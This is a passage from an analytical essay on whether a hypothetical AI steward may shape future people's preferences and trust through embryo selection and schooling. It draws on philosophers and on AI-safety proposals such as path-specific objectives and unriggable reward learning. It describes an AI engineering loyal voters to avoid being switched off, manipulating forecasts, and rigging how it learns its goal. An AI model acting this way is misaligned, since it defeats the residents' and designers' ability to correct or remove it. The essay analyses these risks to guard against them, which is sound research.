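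Habermas's argument also depends on how designed people would feel about their origins. He himself wondered whether they might get used to the idea and say "so what?". If the steward could select for people who would be relaxed about having been selected, hardly anyone would suffer the damage Habermas feared.

### Lewis and the power of one generation over the next

C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's conquest of nature always turns out to be the power of some people over others, and that the ability to shape descendants gives the living power over everyone who comes later. Earlier educators had tried to mould children and mostly failed. The philosopher John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination for poetry, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children had stubbornly resisted such schemes. Each generation had also limited its predecessors' power by rebelling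 against them, but a generation with full control over human nature could decide how rebellious its successors would be.

Lewis also distinguished two kinds of teacher. One passes on values that the teacher also lives by, like an old bird teaching young birds to fly. The other is like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that only an objective morality, binding on both teacher and student, could keep teachers from becoming poultry-keepers. Whether or not he was right about morality, the steward looks like a poultry-keeper, because it teaches residents to like small rooms but does not live in one itself.

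Carlsmith replies that Lewis's standard condemns too many people. If shaping someone's values without an objective morality is tyranny, and there is no objective morality, then ordinary parents, teachers and friends are tyrants. He also denies that a creator who exercises more freedom must leave less for the person created. Suppose you create joy-loving Bob and give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Bob can think about it for as long as he likes, and nothing stops him from making paperclips, but he chooses joy because he cares about it more.

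In another of Carlsmith's examples, you learn that a powerful being created you because you would end up pursuing the goals you now have. You could still quit your job and join the circus, because your brain, body and surroundings are the same as before you heard the news. Someone who thinks any prior cause rules out freedom will disagree, but on that view nobody else is free either.

This is a good reply to the claim that being chosen makes a person unfree, but it depends on Bob being able to deliberate and having a machine that does both things. If his creator had picked someone incapable of considering paperclips, or had supplied a machine with one button, Bob would have had less freedom. Autonomy as an end state measures this kind of freedom, which depends on what Bob is able to do, whoever chose him.

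It doesn't fully answer Lewis, though. Even if each of a thousand residents were as free as Bob, the steward would still have decided in advance how much opposition it would face.

### What it costs to let people change their minds

Zwarthoed argues that cheap preferences are compatible with autonomy as an end state. She compares two ways of raising children to be frugal. A liberal education gives them frugal habits and teaches them to reflect critically on those habits. Conditioning gives them frugal wants but bypasses reflection. Conditioning is probably more reliable, so someone who cares only about satisfying preferences might favour it.

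She thinks that even this person should choose the liberal education, because people who can revise their preferences have better prospects of satisfying them. People have to adapt as technology, work and family life change. Their preferences can also turn out not to suit them. In her example, people brought up to love a vegan diet find that their bodies no longer use plant protein well. If their upbringing has also made them feel ashamed or impure when they eat meat, they will stick to the diet even though it is bad for them. Children also pick up values about sex and religion from many sources, some of them bad. They need to be able to question those values, and the same skills will let them question their cheap preferences.

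These reasons weaken somewhat as the steward's control grows. It could select children physically suited to plain food, keep the settlement much the same from year to year and run every school. Residents would then need to revise their preferences only if the steward had made a mistake or something unexpected happened. One or the other is likely over a lifetime, but the steward may not think so. Designers who want the duty to hold regardless would have to make it a rule, as they did with the others, rather than let it depend on the steward's estimate of what makes people better off.

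People who can revise their cheap preferences may come to want more, and this ability would be of little use if nothing more were available. Zwarthoed therefore concludes that the older generation must leave more than cheap preferences require. It needn't leave as much as possible, since many people brought up frugally will stay frugal, and nobody needs great wealth to reconsider how to live.

Suppose the steward raises a thousand residents who need 10 units each, and 30% of them later revise their preferences and need the ordinary 20. Satisfying everyone now takes

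700 × 10 + 300 × 20 = 13,000 units

a year instead of 10,000. If the budget stays at 10,000 and everyone still gets 10 units, the 300 have only half their wants met and the average falls to 85%.

| Residents who revise to ordinary wants | Units needed to satisfy everyone | Average share of wants met on 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10% | 11,000 | 95% |
| 30% | 13,000 | 85% |
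| 50% | 15,000 | 75% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 50% |

Preferences that are easy to satisfy still greatly reduce the resources needed, because the supply has to grow by 30% instead of doubling. The duty also limits what the steward can take for other purposes. In the earlier example, a steward that owed people only half of what they wanted could provide it with 5,000 units and keep the other 5,000. If 30% of people revise their preferences, it needs 6,500 and can keep 3,500. This matches Zwarthoed's conclusion that parents of frugal children may use up some of what they would otherwise have had to save, but less than if the children could never change.

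The extra units also have to be varied. Zwarthoed borrows this test from Joseph Raz, who held that variety matters more than number. A choice between a flat in the city and a cottage in the country is more meaningful than a choice among many nearly identical houses. So 3,000 units of surplus porridge would not be enough. The steward would have to build some large flats and gardens before anyone asked for them. Zwarthoed leaves the question of how much variety is adequate to further research.

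Letting the steward forecast how many residents will revise is a problem because it can influence that number. On a fixed budget, each additional 1% of residents who revise lowers its score by half a point. It could keep the number down by building no gardens for people to see, or by favouring embryos likely to be incurious, and then truthfully report that few residents want more. The designers would do better to set the reserve themselves, using figures from frugal communities that the steward doesn't run.

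### Approval from people designed to approve

When the residents are thirty, the steward could tell them how it chose them and ask whether they are glad. Almost all of them might say yes. But if an educator can instil cheap preferences, a more elaborate method might also instil approval of those preferences. Zwarthoed calls this pseudo-endorsement. She cites Dworkin's view that endorsement is genuine only if whatever produced it left the person able to judge the preferences critically.

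Consent must exist when the agent acts to make the act permissible, so approval that comes decades later isn't consent and is closer to forgiveness. If later approval could cancel a right, the right would give no protection while the agent was deciding what to do.

Approval might still be evidence that the plan was good for the residents. How strong the evidence is depends on how many would have approved of a bad plan. Suppose that, before asking anyone, we think it equally likely that the plan is good or bad. If 80% of ordinary people would approve of a good plan and 30% of a bad one, then hearing one resident approve raises the probability that the plan is good to

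0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) = 73%

Now suppose the steward selected people who tend to approve, so that 95% would approve of a good plan and 90% of a bad one. One resident's approval would raise the probability that the plan is good only to 51%. A complaint would be stronger evidence, lowering it to 33%. Asking all thousand residents would show whether the plan is good only if we knew both percentages accurately, and they are so close that a small error in either would make the survey useless.

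Approval would be better evidence if the residents could easily have disapproved instead. One check is whether approval falls when the steward does badly. If 95% still approve after the rations have been late for three months, their approval is very little evidence about the rations. The residents also need to be able to dissent safely, for instance in a secret ballot counted by someone other than the steward.

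Residents could also spend a year in a settlement where people get 20 units, to see how many want to come back. This test isn't neutral, because living in a large flat for a year may make them want one. The result would be more convincing if outsiders who spent a year in the steward's settlement also chose to stay.

The best check on selection is to ask people the steward didn't select, such as residents whose parents met without the dating service and conceived at home. If those residents approve as often as the others do, selection doesn't explain the approval. The schools might explain it, since both groups attended them, so the comparison should also include people who grew up elsewhere. Habermas similarly held that we can presume a future person's consent only to what people with otherwise very different values would all agree to. Agreement among people whom one designer chose for their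 similar values doesn't meet that condition.

If the steward chose embryos only for modest needs, the residents' opinion of the plan is largely their own. But if it chose them for trust in the steward, their opinion is partly a result of the plan they are judging.

### Traits the duty forbids

Autonomy as an end state requires that people can form, question and change their aims. Zwarthoed developed this standard for upbringing, but it can apply to any of the steward's four means because it concerns the resulting adults.

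| Trait | Can the person still reconsider? | Does the duty forbid creating it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liking small rooms and plain food | Yes | No, if other options are available |
| A contented temperament | Yes | No |
| Mild trust in the steward, which falls when it fails | Yes | No |
| Shame at wanting more | Only with difficulty | Yes, if the shame is strong enough to prevent reflection |
| Very little curiosity about other ways of living | To some degree | Unclear |
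| Trust that no evidence can shake | Not about the steward | Yes |

The duty therefore rules out giving future people the most dangerous traits of loyalty, but permits giving them most preferences that are easy to satisfy. It also forbids making a child gullible, whether by editing a couple's only embryo or by selecting an embryo for that trait. The rule against manipulation does not clearly forbid selection.

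The duty forbids much less when traits vary by degree. Embryo selection would make each child only slightly more agreeable, and a shift that small would not take away anyone's ability to reconsider or to question the steward. But across the whole settlement, the same shift could leave hardly anyone who would question the steward, and too few stubborn people to organise its removal.

The designers would not violate a duty to respect autonomy that applied to each resident separately. They could add a rule for the whole population, for example that temperaments must vary as widely, and around the same average, as they would without selection. That rule would preserve the opposition, but no particular resident's autonomy could justify it, since each resident can already reconsider.

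## Creating people to serve their creator's purposes

Suppose the steward selects a girl as an embryo because she is likely to trust it. Her trust is mild, her teachers are honest and she can change her mind, so the selection doesn't break the rules against harm and manipulation or the duty to respect autonomy. Many people would still object that the steward created her to gain a supporter.

### The couple who sold their child

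*The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka, 1982) describes a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. As the blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells the story, they want the money for a yacht, and they know they can't cancel the contract once they sign it. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy would be much better off free, but his life is worth living and he doesn't wish he had never been born.

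Because the contract is irrevocable, we have to judge the choice the couple made before conceiving the child. If they could back out after the birth, handing him over would harm him in the ordinary way, because he would already exist and could grow up free. But if they had refused the deal before conception and had a child anyway, they would very probably have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. Their choice therefore doesn't violate a narrow prohibition on harm, though Kavka still thought it outrageous.

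Kavka explained why by extending a principle of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* divides that principle into two requirements, always to treat humanity as an end and never to use it merely as a means. Treating people as ends involves, roughly, giving their interests and choices weight for their own sake. But before conception nobody exists to be treated either way, so Kavka's version also forbids creating rational beings merely as a means.

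The couple break this rule because they create a rational being only for the money. How the boy's life would go played no part in their decision, and his life is tolerable because the master is good-natured. The rule doesn't depend on comparing his life with a better one or with never existing, so the couple can't defend themselves by saying he had no alternative.

The steward is in the position of both the couple and the master, because it selects the girl and later governs her. But she isn't a slave, since she can choose her work, criticise the steward and vote to switch it off. People's horror at Kavka's couple may be mostly horror at slavery. If so, it is weaker evidence against the steward than it first appears.

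### Wronging people without harming them

The couple also seem to violate the boy's rights. James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights, and so wrong them, without making them worse off. Magnusson (2019), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, recounts Woodward's example of Smith, a black man whom an airline refuses to sell a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the airline's racism saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him.

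Similarly, everybody has a right not to be a slave, and the couple create a boy knowing that his master will violate that right. They could not have had the same boy and kept him free, but Woodward compares creating a child in such circumstances to making a promise you know you can't keep. If a man with a bad heart promises to paint your house, knowing he can't do heavy work, his condition doesn't excuse the promise.

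Parfit had already pointed out in 1984 that the person may waive the right, which is a problem for accounts like this. He cited a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was fourteen when he was born. The man was responding to a politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He had had a hard childhood but enjoyed his life, and he rejected the idea that it would have been better if he had never existed. If the supposed victim is glad of the act, it is hard to see what complaint he still has. Surgeons rely on similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely agree.

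Magnusson thinks the comparison with surgery fails. An unconscious patient already exists and has an interest in staying alive, so we can ask what he would say if he were awake. Before conception, there is nobody to have an interest in existing. Expecting the child's later approval doesn't justify creating the child either, because an agent can bring that approval about. In Magnusson's example, members of a cult find a man unconscious and brainwash him into joining. They can confidently expect him to thank them, but that doesn't make the brainwashing permissible.

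Like the cult, the steward makes complaints against it less likely. The trust it selected for gives the girl grounds for complaint and also makes her more likely to waive any complaint. But the cult ignored the brainwashed man's earlier wishes, whereas the girl had none. The cult example therefore shows that an agent can't get permission by producing approval, but not that the steward needed permission.

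Magnusson also rejects the excuse that the child had no other way to exist. A surgeon who amputates a trapped driver's arm to save her life gives her no cause for complaint. But if he had deliberately crashed into her so that he could operate, he could hardly excuse himself by saying that amputation was her best option. Magnusson argues that parents who knowingly create a child whose basic needs they can't meet are like the surgeon who caused the crash. They have put the child in a position where protesting means denouncing his own existence.

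If the steward violates one of the girl's rights, then, it can't excuse this by saying that she would not otherwise have existed. But it is hard to find a right that it violates. Magnusson lists rights to health, nutrition, shelter, protection from neglect and abuse, and adequate parental care, and the girl has all of these. He derives them from the rights of children who already exist, which removes the suspicion that philosophers invented them to solve the non-identity problem. But existing children have no recognised right to have been conceived for good reasons, and a right not to be created as a supporter would only restate Kavka's rule.

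The rights account may also condemn too many births. If a couple are slaves with no hope of escape, any child of theirs will be a slave too, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong the child by having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that avoids this by focusing on exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone. Kavka's couple exploit their son, while the enslaved couple don't exploit their child. The steward gains from the girl's trust, but whether that gain is unfair may depend on whether she gets good government in return, so a competent steward might not be exploiting her.

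### Rights before birth

The steward could also argue that it can't wrong people who don't exist yet, and that if its plan fails, it will never have wronged anyone. Floris (2026) disagrees in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, arguing that "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist, have rights now. Suppose the present generation could protect people two thousand years from now against climate change but spends the money on trivial benefits for itself. Floris thinks it wrongs those distant people when it makes that choice, even if a generation in between solves the problem. He compares this to our duties to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist.

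Floris's argument concerns the distant future, but children due next year seem to be expected persons too. If so, the steward could wrong the next generation on the day it adopts its plan, even if a computer fault then scrambles the embryo scores and the children turn out like any others. The steward can't avoid wronging them by choosing a different embryo, because Floris follows the philosopher Rahul Kumar in holding that we owe such duties to people because they are persons, whichever particular people they turn out to be.

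Floris also argues that expected persons have weaker rights than living people. He says that being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, just as the opportunity to provide schooling matters only because schooling does. He infers that being a person must matter more than being likely to become one. That inference is doubtful, because a £10 note is valuable only for what it buys, but it is worth as much as £10 of groceries.

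Weaker rights can outweigh stronger ones when more is at stake. Floris thinks protecting future people from severe climate damage matters more than trivial benefits for the living, but that the living come first if they need the same money to escape serious hunger. By that reasoning, the steward might be allowed to select trusting embryos if that were the only way to prevent a deadly riot among the present residents. If the steward only wants to stay in charge, no living person's rights conflict with the children's, so it matters little that the children's rights are weaker.

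We still need to know which rights the children have. Floris suggests that future people have a right to the social conditions they need to develop self-respect. A settlement would probably violate that right if it taught its children to value the steward's survival above their own lives, but probably not if it made them slightly more trusting.

### Designing willing servants

Self-respect is also central to a debate in which humans are the creators. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in 2007 and 2011 that if engineers could build an artificial person, with a mind and moral standing like a human's, it would not necessarily be wrong to build one that wants to serve. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes Petersen's comparison with human employees. If someone finds on reflection that they enjoy washing dishes and that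 the pay covers their modest wants, it is reasonable for them to take the job. Petersen concludes that it is permissible to create an AI that will reflect in the same way, reach the same conclusion and gladly wash dishes.

This argument assumes that a life of service can be good for somebody who wants it, and that a choice can be reasonable even if someone else arranged for the person to make it. Neither premise requires the servant to be a machine, and Petersen's 2011 chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, defends designing organic people as well as artificial ones. If he is right, the steward may choose children who will be glad to support it.

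Mark Walker, Maciej Musiał, Bartek Chomanski and Adam Bales have all objected to designing willing servants, for different reasons.

| Objection | Premise it needs | Does the premise carry over to humans whom an AI shapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: it is slavery | A person can be a slave without minding | Yes, but it doesn't make a resident who can vote the steward out a slave |
| Musiał: the unequal relationship impairs the servant's autonomy, freedom and independent identity | The designed person can't become the designer's equal | Yes, especially if the steward also runs the schools and the food supply |
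| Chomanski: creating servants shows the vice of manipulativeness | A creator's attitude can be wrong even if the servant benefits | Only if an AI can have attitudes, or plans that deserve the same criticism |
| Bales: it violates the servant's autonomy | Designing someone to serve willingly violates their autonomy | Yes for complete devotion, but doubtful for mild trust |

Chomanski grants that designed servants might be autonomous and that creating them might do more good than harm. His objection could therefore apply to the steward's contented supporters even if the other objections don't, although it is unclear whether a machine can have a vice.

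Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied to Petersen in 2020 that a human dishwasher's choice is reasonable only because dishwashers had, or should have had, a long childhood in which they could explore their values and reject those of their parents. In their view, designers would owe an artificial person a similar period, with the freedom to rebel, before it committed to a career. The steward's residents have childhoods, but the steward controls their schools, so their choices would meet this standard only if the schools left them real room to rebel.

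Schwitzgebel and Garza also proposed that any AI with human-level moral standing should appreciate its own value. Schwitzgebel gives the example of an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends parts of its body to restaurant diners, then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. The animal gets what it wants, but it doesn't recognise that its life is worth more than a dinner. Schwitzgebel argues that failing to recognise other people's worth is a serious fault, and that it would be odd if your own worth were an exception. He admits that classical utilitarians will disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure.

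His main argument has two premises:

1. A safe and aligned AI system is unable to turn against the values its designers gave it or to resist oppression.
2. An AI system whose moral standing is like a human's ought to have both abilities.

He concludes that nobody should make an AI system of that kind safe and aligned. By "safe" he means we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and by "aligned" he means its goals match ours. The second premise clearly applies to the steward's residents, since nobody doubts that humans have human moral standing. Engineers could also avoid the problem by building a machine that isn't conscious, an option the steward doesn't have with children.

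The first premise is harder to apply here, because a girl who is a third of a standard deviation more agreeable than average can still rebel. To cover people who could rebel but have no inclination to, Schwitzgebel offers another version of the premise, that a person should have the inclination as well as the ability. Under that version, it would be wrong to give people unshakeable loyalty, but a small change in temperament leaves most people with plenty of inclination to resist a government that starves them.

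Schwitzgebel's example of self-respecting service is a custodian at his university who happens to have inexpensive tastes. The custodian has tidied the student cafeteria since the 1980s and never sought promotion. He spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert, and more expensive pleasures don't interest him much. But a robot like him would quit if its working conditions became bad, and it would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. A principle of self-respect can therefore allow the creation of people who are easy to satisfy, but not of people who would put up with anything from the steward.

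Schwitzgebel also considers the defence that a happy servant would not otherwise exist. He imagines parents who have a child only on condition that they will give it a happy life until it is nine and then kill it painlessly, so they can spend the money on other things. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. The case works well against the claim that any treatment of a person is acceptable if they are glad to exist. It is less useful for the steward's girl, because killing a nine-year-old is a separate wrong from creating the child, and the parents could still decide not to do it.

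In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take a position between Petersen's and Schwitzgebel's. They tentatively suggest that designing AIs with specific motivations is not generally wrong, and that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they don't think engineered consent reliably protects an AI, even if it is informed. They worry that an unusually compliant AI could copy itself many times to meet demand, forming an enormous exploited underclass. Human children can't copy themselves, but a steward that chose compliant embryos for every couple could produce a similar result over a few generations.

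### Ordinary parents and the word "merely"

Parents often have children partly for their own reasons, such as wanting company, an heir, help on the farm or care in old age. A reader of a philosophy website asked whether having a child to make yourself happy breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. Cholbi (2017) called this a tricky question, because he thought the exact wording of the rule complicated the first impression that it does.

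Kant's rule against treating people merely as means depends heavily on the word "merely", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that Kant did little to clarify the notion. You use a baker to get bread, and this seems acceptable. One explanation is that the baker can refuse to sell it to you, so your use of him depends on his consent. But no one can consent to their own conception, so a test based on consent would condemn every parent who hoped to get anything out of having a child.

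Another test is whether the creator would have chosen the trait if it brought the creator no advantage. The steward might select against heart disease even if healthy residents were no more likely to support the steward, but it would not select for trust in itself if that trust were useless. The test separates these two cases well, but it is too strict for parents. Suppose a pianist chooses an embryo with a high score for musical ability because she wants someone to play duets with. She would not have chosen that trait otherwise, but she may still love the child for the child's own sake.

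The test is also too lenient in some cases. A steward might select for agreeableness only because it believes agreeable people have happier marriages. It would pass the test, but its population would be just as docile as if it had selected for agreeableness to stay in power.

The test identifies traits that a creator chose as a means. To find out whether the creator is using the child *merely* as a means, we should also ask whether it would give up the trait if people who had it fared badly. The pianist would close the piano if her daughter hated it. Kavka's couple signed away their ability to protect their son. Combining the two questions gives more plausible results:

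| Creator and what it chooses | Would choose it without any advantage? | Would give it up if the child fared badly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka's couple: a life of slavery | No | No | Merely a means |
| The pianist: musical ability | No | Yes | Partly a means |
| A steward determined to stay in power: trust | No | No | Merely a means |
| A steward that also cares about the residents: trust | No | Yes | Partly a means |
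| Either steward: a low risk of heart disease | Yes | Yes | Not a means to the creator's advantage |

"Fared badly" has to mean that people with the trait do badly by some general standard, such as whether they have enough food and are able to leave. It can't mean that the girl would have been better off without the trait, because she would not have existed without the selection. Giving up the trait can only mean that the steward stops selecting for it in later children and does what it can for those already born.

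The second question is harder to answer for loyalty than for musical ability. The pianist's daughter can say that she hates the piano, but a steward that meant to stop if its chosen supporters suffered might never hear about it.

### The dictator and his copies

The same rule can help explain what is wrong with Carlsmith's dictator, who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. The copies are glad to exist, and they may have all the food, shelter and care that Magnusson's rights require. Creating them would violate Schwitzgebel's principle if they valued the regime above themselves, but copies of a dictator could value themselves very highly.

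Kavka's rule is a better explanation if the dictator created the copies to keep his regime in power. He would not have made them loyal if their loyalty were useless to him, and he would still have made them loyal if the regime had ruined their lives. He cares about their happiness only insofar as it is useful to him, so he is using them merely as a means.

But suppose he is vain instead of calculating. He believes that people like him have the best lives, would create loyal copies even if his regime were ending tomorrow, and would make them disloyal if loyalty made them miserable. He is creating them largely for their own sake, so he no longer violates Kavka's rule. It still seems wrong for him to fill the entire future with them.

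A principle against domination, meaning unchecked power over others, explains what is left of the objection. Carlsmith points out that domination requires an agent on both sides. If chance had produced a generation of people who admired the dictator, creating them would not have been domination. But the dictator has used his power to make sure that nobody will ever challenge it. His good opinion of the copies doesn't change this. The people with the clearest complaint are those alive now who wanted a say in the future.

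Bostrom and Shulman raise the same problem for elections, arguing that if it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Creating human voters would be slower but could change an election in a similar way. Suppose 550 of a settlement's 1,000 voters want to switch the steward off and 450 want to keep it. Over the next decade, 110 critics and 90 supporters die, and 200 young voters replace them. If the steward used a method far stronger than today's embryo selection to ensure that all 200 supported it, it would win by 560 votes to 440. The new voters would be sincere and every living critic could still vote, but the steward would have chosen the voters who gave it a majority.

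## Rules that limit the agent's aims instead of protecting a victim

The steward that chose 200 loyal voters harmed none of them, deceived nobody and left every living critic free to vote. A rule that protects victims hardly applies here, because the only people the steward shaped would not exist without its choice. But it shaped them to gain something, and its designers decide what counts as a gain. They could score it so that it gets no credit for changing what people want. This rule would apply equally to people who already exist and people who don't yet.

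### No credit for changing preferences

The steward's actions affect its score by two routes:

- steward's choice → supply → share of wants met
- steward's choice → next generation's preferences → share of wants met

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring an agent only on effects that travel along routes the designers permit. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage by deliberately changing it. People's preferences are a typical example. The designers don't have to specify which preferences are good, only that the agent gets no reward for altering them.

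To score an action, the designers choose a default action, such as leaving the clinic and the school alone, and predict the preferences people would have after it. They then score the real action as if people had those preferences:

credited score of action *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z* under the default action)

Here *U* is the ordinary score and *Z* is the delicate part of the world. For the steward, the credited share of wants met is the ration divided by 20 units, the amount the next generation would have needed under the default.

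| Plan | Ration | Actual needs | Actual share met | Credited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Select people with cheap preferences | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Double the supply | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Replace home kitchens with a canteen | 12 | 16 | 75% | 60% |

Under this rule, selecting people who are easy to satisfy scores no higher than doing nothing, and it scores lower if it uses any resources. If it uses none, the two plans tie, so the designers would also need a tie-breaker in favour of leaving people alone.

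Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. Similarly, a steward whose residents became frugal by themselves could adjust the supply to suit them, but it couldn't gain by planning to make them frugal.

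The rule doesn't prevent the steward from changing people unintentionally, as the canteen example shows. The canteen wastes less food than home kitchens, which raises the ration from 10 units to 12, and the steward gets credit for that. But children who grow up with a canteen never learn to want a kitchen, so their needs fall from 20 units to 16.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system. Users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in their tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Tastes drifted a little even when the system recommended topics at random.

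The rule therefore makes people safe only if their preferences are stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. That is less reassuring for six-year-olds in a settlement where one system runs the canteen, the clinic and the school.

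If the designers mark only material wants as delicate, the steward can still gain by making residents trust it, because residents who trust it keep it in office. If they mark trust as delicate too, the steward plans as if it will face the same opposition whichever embryos it selects. But it then also ignores the trust it would earn by governing well, so it has one less reason to explain itself to voters.

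Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice. Beyond a single step, experiments also generally can't isolate the effects that travel along one route. Designers can't raise the same generation twice, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions to estimate what it would otherwise have wanted.

### A goal the agent cannot steer

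Suppose the designers tell the steward to find out what the next generation wants and then provide it. The steward can influence what it finds out. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1.

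If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. The child will ask its mother even if it loses a point by doing so, because 9 is still more than 1. If both parents would say "doctor", the child does better to stay undecided and head for the bank without asking, because a 50% chance of 10 points is worth more than a certain 1. A steward in that position might cancel the residents' survey because it already knows the answer.

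They define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the goal it should expect to learn, averaged over the possibilities.
- It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot alter, so that the agent can discover the goal but not create it.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

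The steward could do something similar with the harvest. Suppose good harvests provide 20 units a head and bad ones 10, each is equally likely, and the next generation is equally likely to need 20 units a head or 10. If harvests and needs are unrelated, people go short only when they need 20 units and the harvest is bad, and the average share of wants met is 87.5%. Now suppose the steward, before it knows how the harvest will turn out, programs the clinic to select people who need 10 units if the harvest is bad and people who need 20 if it is good. The share of wants met rises to 100%, but a check on average need would miss the change because the chance that the generation needs only 10 units is still one half.

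To make a process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If its instruction is to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned it on, writing a different one gains it nothing. The formula is

P(goal | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(goal | history)

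The sum covers every history that could have followed if the agent had acted on a fixed default policy. For the steward, this would mean giving the next generation what it would have wanted if the steward had never run the clinic or the school.

This removes the gain from making people easy to satisfy, but it also makes the steward serve the wants of people who may never exist. If Ana would otherwise have had a son with another man, the steward's goal includes his love of gardens instead of her actual daughter's love of workshops. The two sets of wants may be similar over a whole generation, but they don't have to be.

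A bigger weakness is that a steward with a fixed goal has just as much reason to stay in office to pursue it, and loyal residents are just as useful to it. The designers can't easily correct the goal later either. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even "asking a parent" needs exact definitions of "asking" and "parent" before the agent starts, and "what the next generation would have wanted" needs several more.

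### The preferences people would have had anyway

Two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared also refer to a world without the agent's influence. Their model lets the person's scoring change over time and includes an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. The preferences that develop under this policy count as the person's natural preferences.

The natural-shifts reward scores what actually happens by those natural preferences:

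score = Σ over steps, Σ over *θ*, of P(*θ* at that step | inaction) × *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(what happens)

Each *θ* is a state of mind a person could be in, and *R*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the corresponding reward function. Suppose that without the steward, 80% of the next generation would need 20 units and 20% would need 10. A ration of 10 then scores 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%, however many contented people the steward creates. Scoring by the preferences people would have had without the steward is better than scoring by the first generation's preferences, because the steward builds workshops if the grandchildren would have come to prefer them.

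Carroll and colleagues treat Farquhar's proposal as implicitly similar to theirs, but the two can differ in whether they reward an agent for selecting loyal residents. The natural-shifts reward uses natural preferences only to judge outcomes. The actual residents still vote, so the agent benefits from selecting loyal ones. A path-specific objective can assume the default level of trust throughout the calculation, including in the predicted vote.

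The natural-shifts reward can also push people away from their natural preferences. An assistant that scores itself by Derek's natural wish to be a poet will still talk him into a life he comes to hate. And if people would have grown up prejudiced or frightened without the AI, the AI earns no reward for helping them do better.

Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids influence. The AI scores each moment by the preferences people have at the time, but may use only policies that satisfy

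P(preferences over time | policy) = P(preferences over time | inaction)

The constraint covers the probabilities of future people's preferences, whoever those people turn out to be. If the steward delays a couple's train by a minute, the couple may conceive a different child, but the range of preferences that child might have stays much the same. Selecting an embryo for contentment changes the range, so the constraint forbids it. Applying the constraint doesn't require showing that anyone is worse off, which is an advantage over the rule against harm.

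However, the rule also forbids almost everything else. It rules out the canteen and any new book that changes readers' minds. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction was the only optimal policy under the rule.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the agent's influence, measured against a reference policy, instead of banning it. This would let the steward open the canteen, but the designers would have to keep the reference fixed. If the reference is reset every year and the steward may lower needs by 1% a year, needs can fall from 20 units to 15.6 in 25 years without the steward ever breaking the limit.

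### No neutral upbringing to measure against

Inaction is easy to imagine for a recommender system, because people can close the app, but harder for the steward, because nobody gets fed if it does nothing. If the designers define inaction as handing the settlement to a human council, they have to predict what the council's schools would teach. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and say that this is a reason for more caution about influence.

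Upbringing is an even harder case because no education is neutral, an objection Zwarthoed raised against Lippert-Rasmussen. She adds that adults also shape children's preferences unintentionally through what they leave behind, because people learn to like what is available. For example, few people today miss the dodo, which died out long before they were born.

Suppose the steward's school produces adults who need 15 units each, and the ration is 10. How much influence it has had depends on the comparison:

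| Baseline upbringing | Needs under the baseline | Effect of the steward's school | Credited share of wants met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teachers, with commercial advertising | 20 | Lowers needs by 5 | 50% |
| Human teachers in a frugal village | 12 | Raises needs by 3 | 83% |
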